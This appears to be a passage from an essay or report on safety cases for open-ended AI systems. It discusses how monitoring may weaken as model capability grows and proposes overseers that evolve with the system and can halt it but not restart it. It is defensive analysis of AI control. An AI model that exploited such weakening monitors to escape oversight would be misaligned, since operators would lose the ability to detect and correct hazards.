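Engineers can patch a particular exploit, but it is harder to answer the objection that monitoring may get weaker just as it becomes more important. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as their capabilities increase, so it wants the first of its proposed thresholds to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. An open-ended system makes this problem worse if its later artifacts are also harder to understand. Operators could then see a clean record either because the system is safe or because the monitors no longer recognise problems.

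Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system and might themselves be open-ended. An overseer that keeps learning would need its own safety case, for the same reasons as the system it monitors. Operators could make that case easier by letting the overseer raise alarms and stop the system, but not restart it or loosen its limits. A false alarm would then cause some delay, but failing to detect a hazard would be as dangerous as before.
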